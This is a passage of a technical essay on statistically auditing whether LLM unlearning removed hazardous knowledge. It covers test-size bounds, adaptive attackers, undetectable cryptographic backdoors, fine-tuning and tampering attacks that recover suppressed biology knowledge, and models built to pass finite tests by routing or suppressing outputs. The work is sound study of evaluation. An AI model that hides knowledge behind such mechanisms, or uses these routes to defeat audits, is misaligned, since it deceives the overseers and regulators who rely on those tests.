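Published reports often omit the data a reader needs for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for its chatbot Claude 2. Testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and in four cases they judged the model's response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual replies, but a reader cannot calculate an interval for the share of the 1,640 replies that were harmful, because Anthropic did not report how many were.

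### Restarted audits and repaired models

The formula also uses the same success probability p for every attempt. If independent attempts have different probabilities, the limit still holds for their average, but that average is a poor predictor of results with a larger budget.

The usual derivation fixes n in advance, but this matters less when every attempt fails. Suppose a tester stops early because she runs out of money, then states the limit for the attempts she has made. Her statement is false only if she has seen a run of failures that had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the 95% guarantee still holds.

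Discarding results breaks the guarantee. If 1% of attempts on a model succeed, the model still passes an audit of 300 attempts about 5% of the time. Suppose its developer responds to each successful attack with a patch that does nothing, restarts the count and publishes the first clean audit. The model then has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of the first ten audits, and readers could not tell the published report from an honest one.

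Patching the model raises a different problem, because the earlier recovery attempts failed against a model that the developer no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this problem for software, where a repair may add a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. In their view, only a long run without software failures after the repair can restore confidence. The same seems true when a developer trains an unlearned model further to close a leak, since training that hides one set of facts can expose another.

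### What existing test suites can miss

The formula also gives the chance that a model with a given success rate passes a test of a given size. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification and examines eight public test suites. The suites test general chatbot safety rather than removed knowledge, but the arithmetic is the same.

Kaur works for APIsec, a security vendor that could benefit from doubts about free public tests. However, the figures are easy to check because they depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rate. The table below applies (1 − p)^n to five of the suites, and the results match every figure Kaur gives for them.

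| Suite | Prompts | Passes at p = 1% | Passes at p = 0.1% | Passes at p = 0.01% | 95% limit after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |

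Most of these suites are large enough to catch a model that misbehaves once in 100 prompts. Getting the chance of a false pass below 5% takes 299 prompts at that rate, 2,995 at one in 1,000 and 29,956 at one in 10,000. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 prompts passes AdvBench 95% of the time, but an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts at the same rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

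The table flatters the suites in some respects. Their prompts come in families, so the true chance of a false pass is higher. The suites at the two ends of the table also do not try to extract harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges both points and treats the comparison as one of size only. (Kaur goes on to ask how far a clean result should shift belief between two rival rates, which is a Bayesian question.)

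### The limit that software engineers reached

Aircraft engineers faced this statistical problem decades earlier. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and manufacturers were using software to control more of the flight. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

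They model a flight program as receiving K inputs per unit of time and failing on each with probability p. It then fails within time t with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is the same formula as the attacker's chance of success, with inputs in place of attempts. If the program just meets a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten copies running in parallel would take 114,155 years on average to produce their first failure. They would have to run without a failure for about three times as long to give 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement.

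Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a program receives only one input a day in service, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a first failure drops to 1.32 years. Auditors of language models may not have this advantage, because attackers can also send prompts quickly, and a model with public weights may have many attackers and only one auditor.

Repairing faults does not get around the limit either. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364, so about twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often.

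Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

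The same problem arises when a developer puts an output filter in front of an unlearned model. With 3,000 failed attempts against each safeguard alone, she can bound each success rate at 0.1%. She can multiply the two bounds only if attacks that get past one safeguard are no better than others at getting past the second. The product would be one in a million, which would take 3 million attempts to show directly. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish this kind of independence at very low rates, because the joint failures that would disprove it are too rare to see.

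Readers often thought the 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed lower limit on the failure rate that testing could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit. The failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on how much testing someone can afford, and cheap computers had made very long tests possible. With such long tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works properly and whether the procedure for checking results judges each one correctly.

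A large developer can probably afford 3 million prompts, so the same shift applies to unlearning. If the judge grading the replies randomly misses half of the successful recoveries, the true limit is twice the reported one. If it always misses a certain kind of answer, such as those in a particular foreign language, the reported limit does not cover those answers, however many replies the tester collects.

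### Exact bounds from the model's own probabilities

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to give bounds that hold with certainty instead of 95% confidence. It starts from the fact that a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. All the model's possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. Someone who could follow every path and label every reply as harmful or harmless could add up the probabilities of the harmful replies to get the exact probability of harm.

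The tree is far too large for that, so Nazeri and colleagues search part of it. They use the model's activations to find the direction that separates harmful replies from harmless ones, and they explore the most promising branches first. Whenever a partial reply already counts as harmful, they add its probability to a running total and drop that branch. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it is a lower bound on the probability of harm. The bound still holds if they choose branches poorly, but it is weaker.

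One experiment compared ordinary sampling with a search for harmful replies, using a small Llama model, a question about making explosives, and 1,000 generated tokens for each method. Sampling produced no harmful reply and gave a two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The search showed that the probability was at least 0.0000425%. At that probability, sampling would need about 2.4 million replies on average to produce one harmful reply. The search can therefore show that a harmful reply is possible when thousands of samples would probably miss it.

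It is still subject to the zero-failure bound, because a lower bound cannot establish that harm is rare. The upper limits that Nazeri and colleagues report are ordinary Clopper–Pearson limits, which shrink only as the number of samples grows. In principle, the same tree could give an upper bound that holds with certainty, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the complete replies known to be harmless. But to bring that bound down to one in a million, the search would have to cover all but a millionth of the probability, which is infeasible when a model can word a harmless answer in countless ways.

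Each lower bound holds only for one prompt and one choice of sampling settings, and computing it requires access to the model's internal activations as well as its token probabilities. It also depends on a trusted rule for what counts as harmful. In the explosives experiment, the rule was a list of three chemical names, so a reply that mentioned one of them in passing counted as harmful. For unlearning, a positive lower bound is evidence of retained knowledge only if it is well above what a reference model gives for the same prompt.

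## Why the bounds do not cover an attacker who adapts

The zero-failure bound limits the average success rate over the attempts that an auditor samples, but an attacker needs only one attempt that works. Suppose an auditor samples evenly from 10,000 possible prompts, and only one of them always makes the model reveal the knowledge. The average success rate is 0.01%, and an audit of 300 random prompts misses the working one 97% of the time. The auditor then correctly reports that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed, but an attacker who finds the working prompt succeeds every time.

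To put this formally, let P(a) be the probability that the auditor picks attempt a, and s(a) the probability that a succeeds against this model. The bound applies to the sum over all attempts

p = Σ P(a) · s(a)

while the attacker looks for the largest s(a). Since P(a) · s(a) cannot exceed p, a limit on p also limits each single attempt: s(a) is at most p/P(a). After 300 failures the limit on p is 0.99%, so this tells the auditor something only about attempts that make up more than 0.99% of her sampling. Any rarer attempt might work every time.

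Engineers who test safety software can reasonably rely on an average failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines a system's failure probability as its chance of failing on a random demand, where demands follow an "operational profile" that describes how often each kind occurs in service. This definition suits the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, because the demands do not come from an adversary who studies the software to find ones it mishandles.

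### When the attacker samples differently from the auditor

An auditor can extend the bound to an attacker whose choices differ from hers by a limited amount. Let Q(a) be the probability that the attacker picks attempt a, and suppose that Q(a) is never more than w times P(a). Then

attacker's success rate = Σ Q(a) · s(a) ≤ w · Σ P(a) · s(a) = w · p

The success rate can rise at most w-fold, and it rises that much if every successful attempt is one the attacker favours by the full factor w.

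| Largest ratio w | 95% limit after 300 failures | After 3,000 failures | After 3 million failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | none | none | 1.0% |

An attacker needs no special skill to reach a ratio of 100. One who draws 100 attempts from the auditor's own distribution, tries them all and keeps the best is at most 100 times as likely as the auditor to end up with any given attempt. After 300 failures, the bound therefore barely limits the success rate of even this simple attacker.

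If the auditor knows how the attacker's choices differ from hers, she can correct for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes such a correction for AI systems whose test cases do not match real use. Testers sort the cases into classes, estimate how common each class will be in service, and re-weight the results. Suppose an auditor made 270 attempts in English and 30 in Swahili, and all failed, but she expects attackers to use Swahili 90% of the time. The ratio w is 9 and the limit rises to 8.9%. The 30 Swahili failures on their own give a limit of 9.5%, so the English attempts contributed very little.

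The correction breaks down when the attacker uses a method the auditor never sampled. If the auditor tried only prompts and the attacker fine-tunes the model, P(a) is zero and no finite w exists. An attacker who optimises a prompt causes nearly the same problem. There are about 10^450 strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Even if the auditor sampled uniformly from all of them, an attacker who found one particular string by search would have a w of about 10^450, which is finite but too large for any audit to offset.

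### A model that passes any finite test

For any finite list of queries, there is a model that has the knowledge but answers every listed query as a model without it would. Combining a knowledgeable model with a table of a reference model's replies to the listed queries gives such a model, provided the reference model lacks the knowledge. The combined model returns the stored reply for each listed query and sends every other query to the knowledgeable model.

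This trick requires the developer to know the list, which is quite possible with a public test such as WMDP. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) asks when an evaluator can trust a score if the model's developer may have had the test questions. An evaluator who sees only the answers to those questions can trust the score if and only if a small number of inputs accounts for nearly all of the inputs that matter. Some uses meet this condition. For example, 10,000 distinct words make up nearly 93% of a 4.2-billion-word collection from Reddit, so a tester could use a moderate number of words to check a program that reads English aloud. Talwar's evaluator assumes the worst about any input missing from her sample. An auditor who did the same with recovery attempts would have to count every untried prompt as a success.

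Talwar also shows that fresh queries help if the right answers obey a known rule. For example, if a function should satisfy f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), a tester can check its value at x by querying it at random points r and x + r, which the developer could not have prepared for. Facts about pathogens follow no such rule, although Talwar compares the technique to shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question.

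The auditor can also keep her queries secret until the developer has finished the model. Even then, a finite number of queries cannot rule out retained knowledge, as Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves for testers who see only a model's outputs. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on a set of "trigger" inputs. If a random test query is a trigger with probability ε, then m queries all miss the trigger set with probability (1 − ε)^m. Whenever they miss, the tester's records are the same for both models, so she cannot tell which one she has. For one of the two models, the average error of her risk estimate is therefore at least

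(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

where δ is the share of triggers among the inputs that the model meets in actual use, and L is the extra harm that a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.1% and both δ and L are 1, an audit of 300 queries leaves an error of at least 0.19 on that scale.

Srivastava's figure of 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of hitting such a trigger set restates the zero-failure bound and holds only for that value of ε. For any number of queries m, the tester would probably miss a small enough trigger set. If ε is 1/(100m), she misses it at least 99% of the time.

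In the worst case, the tester gains nothing by choosing each query based on earlier replies. Srivastava scatters the triggers evenly at random, so every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. But triggers scattered this way are just as hard for an attacker to find, and the guaranteed error shrinks to at most εL/4, or 0.00025 in the example. As Srivastava points out, triggers can be rare in testing and common in use only if someone has information that the tester lacks.

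### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptography can supply that kind of information. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret mark. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The program works normally, but the company sells customers tiny changes to their applications, such as altering a few digits of the requested amount, that guarantee approval.

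Their most general method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The altered model changes its output only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can query both the altered model and the original, but lacks the key, cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's weights in small steps.

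A tester who reads the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. To plant one, the trainer runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers.

These results assume a malicious trainer and a tester with limited computing power, since unlimited search would find the backdoor. They also assume that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. The models are classifiers, which choose between labels, and the constructions that stay hidden when the tester inspects the weights cover only two simple kinds of network.

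Under these assumptions, there are some properties that nobody can certify by examining the finished model. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If the method allowed an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that no feasible test could distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input could fool it. By analogy, a dishonest developer could claim to have removed knowledge while hiding it behind a signature check, and an auditor without the key would see only failed recovery attempts. This extends the argument of Goldwasser and colleagues, who did not study unlearning.

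A regulator who does not trust the developer has to take this possibility seriously. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) goes further, arguing that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer.

### Ordinary unlearning, where nobody hides anything

Most developers who use unlearning want to remove the knowledge and do not install a secret key. The worst-case proofs show that finite testing cannot rule out a model with hidden knowledge, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces one.

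*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think that an attacker cannot install a cryptographic backdoor only by labelling training examples to teach the model which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker could not have installed it this way. Known cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit by tampering with the randomness of training or by writing directly into the weights.

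Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the theory. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem is less reassuring for an auditor whose attempts have all failed, because the defender needs examples that set off the trigger and this auditor has none. Kaneko also notes that the result is about working out the rule, not about noticing that a backdoor exists.

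Unlearning can also leave knowledge in place without any trigger rule or bad intent. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports "shallow unlearning", in which models pass behavioural tests while traces of the forgotten material remain in their internal representations. RMU, whose developers were open about its limits, lost most of its effect after further training on a handful of unrelated examples. Developers may even select for this kind of result unintentionally, because adjusting a method until the published attacks fail tends to produce a model that resists those attacks, whether or not the knowledge is gone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences tested only against fixed or low-compute attacks look more robust than they are, and that stronger adaptive attacks get past them.

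Still, accidental hiding is probably much cruder than encryption. If one simple mechanism suppresses the knowledge, several attacks may recover it. The result of a strong attack that the auditor can run may then indicate how well an unknown attack would do.

### Tampering with a model to predict unknown prompts

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using hazardous biology texts as the material to forget, and saved eight versions at different stages of each method. Adding one model published by other researchers gave them 65 models. They ran eleven attacks on each and measured the change in its WMDP biology score.

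Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or training it further. Che and colleagues optimised each attack to work on any question, so that it could not just supply the answer to a particular one. They treated the prompt attacks as stand-ins for prompts that nobody has invented yet, and looked at whether the results of the tampering attacks predicted how well the prompt attacks worked.

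On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack, which it kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. An auditor could therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve.

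Tampering by disturbing the activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text was useful for prediction, because the results were positively correlated with those of the prompt attacks, though the correlation was weaker for the secret attack. Che and colleagues also predicted the best prompt attack's success from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some involved tampering.

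Eight methods produced nearly all of the 65 models, so the models are not independent trials. If they were, the five exceptions would be compatible with fine-tuning falling short on up to 15.5% of similar models. If we count methods instead, even if there were no exceptions among the eight, the results would be compatible with fine-tuning falling short for up to 31% of new methods. That calculation also treats the eight methods as a random sample of all methods, which they are not.

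More importantly for an auditor, the study has little evidence about models on which fine-tuning fails. Only models trained with TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attackers during training, largely resisted fine-tuning, and they struggled to write fluently. The study shows that fine-tuning usually matches or beats prompts on models with recoverable knowledge, but an auditor whose fine-tuning recovers nothing cannot conclude from this that prompts would fail too.

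The finding also weakened when Che and colleagues moved away from the original setting:

- On a different biology test from the UK institute, the gains that tampering produced on WMDP were mostly poor predictors of a model's score.
- On nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight, but with so few models there was no clear correlation.
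- Against Cascade, a commercial attack that works through a conversation of several turns, tampering did not generally come out ahead, though the results correlated.

All the models came from Llama 3, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. The Cascade result is the most relevant to an adaptive attacker, because changing course after each reply is more like holding a conversation than sending a fixed string.

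### Measured elicitation gaps

The elicitation gap, the shortfall between what testers drew out of a model and what someone could, depends on the attacker's budget. If S*(b) is the highest score that anyone with budget b could get from the model, and S is the score that the testers got, then

gap(b) = S*(b) − S

Nobody knows S*(b), but researchers can measure the difference between a weaker and a stronger elicitation attempt. The weaker attempt's gap is at least this large, and the stronger attempt has an unknown gap of its own.

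*Frontier Lag* (2026) credits the diagnosis to the UK institute and two other organisations that test AI systems, Apollo Research and METR. It concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one test configuration unless the test conditions are reported with it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should therefore publish their results as lower bounds on capability, along with the methods behind them.

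The results from Che and colleagues show how large the gap can be after unlearning. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods, using the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
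| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompt attacks added 1 to 14 points for each of the eight methods. Tampering added 8 points for TAR and 31 to 47 for the others. An auditor who had tried only the five prompt attacks on Representation Rerouting would have reported a score near chance and missed at least 38 points.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to have raised the scores mostly by teaching the models new knowledge, because a single training step on harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. (Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning runs took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.) For TAR, even 36% is below the 46% that a model can get by picking the longest answer, so that score is weak evidence of any knowledge.

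Prompts did much better in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, where they recovered nearly as much from the unlearned model as from one that had undergone no unlearning. The two studies used different facts, prompts and scoring methods, so we can't use a small gap for prompts in one setting to predict the gap in another.

Developers have also measured the gap on their own models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, as dangerous as they could before releasing it. They trained the model further in biology and computer security, assuming an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to train such a model from scratch.

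The gap varied by subject. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, and the retrained one scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser. The retrained model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In computer security, retraining improved results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four points. The retrained model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests and on average across its evaluations. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

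This was a much stronger attempt than asking the released model questions, but it still gives only a lower bound on S*(b). Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also suggest that an attacker might gain more than they did by training the model on hazardous biology documents, which OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

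The choice of budget still depends on a judgement about who the attacker is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that its elicitation effort should match the resources of the relevant attackers. The paper endorses the principle but notes that the policy gives too little detail about those resources or about how much computing power the developer uses for fine-tuning.

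## Measuring whether an attack would find retained knowledge

When an attack recovers nothing from an unlearned model, the auditor needs to know whether it would have succeeded if the model still had the knowledge. She can estimate this by running the attack on positive controls, which are models known to have the knowledge. The share of these models on which the attack succeeds is an estimate of its detection power, the probability that it recovers knowledge that is there. A failed attack is weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge when the attack's detection power is low.

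### Counting positive controls

Suppose the attack recovers the knowledge from all three positive controls. An attack with 37% power would also do this about 5% of the time, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore claim only that the power exceeds 37%. If the attack succeeds on all k independent controls, applying the zero-failure bound to its misses gives a lower limit on its power of 0.05^(1/k).

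| Controls, all recovered | Power exceeds (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 45 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

At a power of 37%, the attack would miss the knowledge in 63% of the models that have it, so three controls do little to make a failed attack informative. To show that the power is above 90%, the auditor needs 29 controls with no misses, or 46 with one miss.

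The formula assumes that the controls are independent and that the auditor finalized the attack before running it on them. If she adjusts its settings until it works on her three controls, their success is weak evidence that it would work on a fourth. Three copies of one model that hide the knowledge in the same way also provide less evidence than three different models, just as reworded prompts provide less evidence than different attacks.

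The original model, before unlearning, is the easiest positive control to obtain, but its knowledge is not hidden, so almost any attack succeeds on it. Li and colleagues had a slightly harder control in the original Yi-34B, whose refusals GCG quickly overcame. That success did not show whether GCG could reach knowledge behind the scrambled activations that RMU produces, which they needed to know to interpret its failure on the RMU version.

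### Models that never had the knowledge

A test that is positive for every model has a power of 100% but can't show which models have the knowledge. The auditor therefore also needs negative controls, models that lack the knowledge, to measure how often the test gives a false positive. The soft-token attack failed this check because it elicited TOFU answers from models that had never been trained on TOFU.

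Relearning attacks need a second kind of negative control, a set of questions on unrelated subjects. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr after unlearning by gradient ascent. Further training raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 16.5 points, but also raised its accuracy on general questions from 26.3% to 54.5%. The unlearning had damaged the whole model and the training partly repaired it, so the gain on the forgotten material may not be recovered knowledge. Three similarly damaged versions of a Llama model gained at most 1.2 points on the forgotten material, so the repair doesn't always happen, and the auditor has to check for it in each case.

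### A panel of models with known status

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, checked their test on models whose status they knew. They used nine open models from five families, each with at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds per model, for a total of 45 combinations, which they call cells.

In each cell they trained the model further on eight facts with nonsense subjects and objects, four to forget later and four to keep. The resulting "injected" model knows all eight. They then repeated the training without the four facts to forget, to get a reference model that had never seen them.

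Their test, a screen for facts that the model has kept, uses the model's loss on a fact. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, measured in nats, so a low loss suggests that the model knows the fact. For each fact they calculate

Δ = loss of the tested model − loss of the base model

where the base model is the one they started from, before it learned any of the invented facts. Subtracting its loss allows for the fact that some answers are easier to guess than others. They calculate Δ for the four forgotten facts and for 16 comparison facts of the same kind that no model has ever seen. If the tested model has kept the forgotten facts, their Δ values should be lower than those of the comparison facts. A rank test checks whether they are lower than chance would explain, and if so, the screen rejects the model.

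The screen tests each fact in wordings that Yang and Yeung did not use in training or unlearning. A common criterion in the field instead compares an unlearned model with the reference on the training wordings. Models that met this criterion had a loss on new wordings 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, so they had kept much of the knowledge and lost mainly the familiar phrasing.

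To measure how well the screen works, Yang and Yeung wrote a set of question templates, sealed it, and used it only once, on a panel of models that included these four.

| Model in the panel | What it does with the forgotten facts | Result in 45 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Injected model | Knows them and hides nothing | Screen rejected it in 45 |
| Reference model | Never learned them | Screen accepted it in 44 |
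| Entity router | Sends questions that name a forgotten subject to the base model and all others to the injected model | Screen rejected it in 35 |
| Output suppression | Knows them, but a penalty of 10 lowers the score of every token in the answers | Screen accepted it in 28, and the full set of query-only tests in 12 |

If the cells were independent, the screen's 45 rejections out of 45 would imply that its power on the injected model is above 94%. But five runs of the same model with different seeds probably resemble one another. For another result in the same study, a count of zero in 45, Yang and Yeung give an upper limit of 6.4% counting cells and 28.3% counting the nine models. The same adjustment would reduce the lower limit on the screen's power from 94% to 72%. The one false alarm in 45 on the reference model is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, even if the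 cells are independent.

The router result is harder to interpret. On a question about a forgotten fact, the router gives exactly the base model's answer, which contains no trace of the knowledge. The screen caught the router because the comparison answers came from the injected model, whose losses had drifted during training, and the two sets of answers didn't match. Sending the comparison questions to the base model as well would remove this mismatch, so 35 in 45 measures how well the screen detects a router whose builder failed to do that.

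Output suppression is the cruder trick, but it worked better. The penalty of 10 reduces the odds of each answer token by a factor of about 22,000 and leaves the knowledge intact. The screen checks only whether a model has forgotten too little, so a model that seems to have forgotten too much can pass. A second test, which compares the loss on the forgotten facts with the reference model's loss, caught most of these cases. But in 12 cells the penalty happened to put the loss close to the reference's, and the model passed every test that relies only on queries. An adversary who chose the penalty separately for each model would presumably pass more often. Yang and Yeung make a finite-query argument like Srivastava's. They also say that catching this trick requires either access to the model's internals or further training, which reveals it because the suppressed model relearns the facts at once.

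The panel also exposed a fault in the test. Yang and Yeung had first planned to certify a model only if it passed the screen and met two fixed limits, including a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it was supposed to keep. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models qualified. When they ran the controls through the same procedure, the injected model met the limit on kept facts in only 4 of 45 cells, although it had just learned those facts, and the reference model was certified in only 1. Without these controls, they might have concluded that almost every unlearning method fails, when the limits were so strict that even a perfect method would rarely meet them.

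### Too few facts to reject anything

Yang and Yeung first ran the screen with four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, and it rejected none of the 820 unlearned models. This result is not evidence that unlearning worked, because the test could not have rejected any model, regardless of what knowledge the model retained.

There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight facts have the lowest Δ values. If a model has no special knowledge of the four forgotten facts, each choice is equally likely, so even the most extreme result has a probability of 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models in each cell. To keep the overall risk of a false rejection at 5%, they used a correction that, with 20 models, requires the most extreme result in a cell to have a probability of at most 5%/20, or 0.25%. The test therefore could not detect retained knowledge in a cell of that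 size, even if a model knew all four facts perfectly.

In general, a rejection is possible only if

C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

where m is the number of forgotten facts, n the number of comparison facts, K the number of models tested together and α the accepted risk of a false rejection. With 16 comparison facts, the number of possible choices rises to 4,845, and the same screen rejected 498 of the 820 models. Eight comparison facts would have met the condition. They are also nearly free, because the auditor only has to invent them and ask about them, without training anything. Meeting the condition makes rejection possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the test notices a small amount of leftover knowledge.

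The comparison facts must also be about as hard to guess as the forgotten ones. On TOFU they were much harder, and the screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. A reference model trained without the forgotten authors can partly infer the answers about them from the style of the rest, so its loss on those answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 on the comparison questions. An unlearned model could reach a loss of 8 on the forgotten questions only by doing worse on them than a model that had never seen the authors.

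### What passing the screen shows

The powered screen did not reject 322 models. Yang and Yeung then asked how many of these were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. They based the equivalence margin on the differences between several reference models that they trained in the same way. For a typical family of models, nine in ten of these differences on individual facts were below 0.93 nats.

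With this margin, only 28% of the 322 models were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. The median gap was 1.93 nats, about twice the margin. A gap can mean that a model kept some knowledge or that unlearning pushed its loss too high, so the other 72% did not necessarily all keep knowledge. But an auditor who reported that 322 models had passed would make the results look much better than the equivalence test supports.

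The margin also depends on how noisy the training is. In their final certificate, Yang and Yeung used a separate margin for each family, and 38 of the 820 models qualified. Of these, 29 were Qwen models, which had the widest margin at 2.92 nats. When the narrowest family margin, 0.82 nats, was applied to all of them, only four models qualified.

### Graded controls and the smallest detectable amount

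It is easy to detect knowledge in a model that still knows all the facts it was meant to forget. An unlearned model is more likely to retain some of them, or weaker traces of many, so the auditor also needs control models that know less.

Yang and Yeung made such controls by blending the injected model's weights with the reference model's in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%. The screen accepted the blends more often the closer they were to the reference, as it should. However, a model with a quarter of the injected weights doesn't necessarily have a quarter of the knowledge, so the proportions can be used to rank the controls but not to measure how much each one knows.

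An auditor who wants to say how much knowledge her attack would detect could start with a model that lacks the knowledge, such as one of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, and teach different numbers of facts to different copies. Suppose she teaches 20 facts to each of 14 copies and 50 facts to each of another 14, and her attack detects the knowledge in 9 of the first group and all 14 of the second. At 95% confidence, its chance of detecting the knowledge is at least about 39% for 20 facts and at least about 81% for 50. If the attack then fails on the audited model, she can say that it would probably have detected 50 such facts, but not that it would have detected 20.

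The earlier calculation, which found that a model must know about fifty WMDP answers to be detected four times in five, assumed that a model gives every answer it knows. Graded controls also test that assumption, because they can vary in how deeply they hide the knowledge and in how much of it they have. An output filter, a router, a password and RMU can all hide the same 50 facts, but an attack that beats the filter may fail against RMU. The smallest detectable amount therefore depends on how the knowledge is hidden, and each method of hiding needs its own set of controls. Testing five amounts and four methods, with 14 copies of each combination, would take 280 models, which is feasible with small models and very expensive with large ones.

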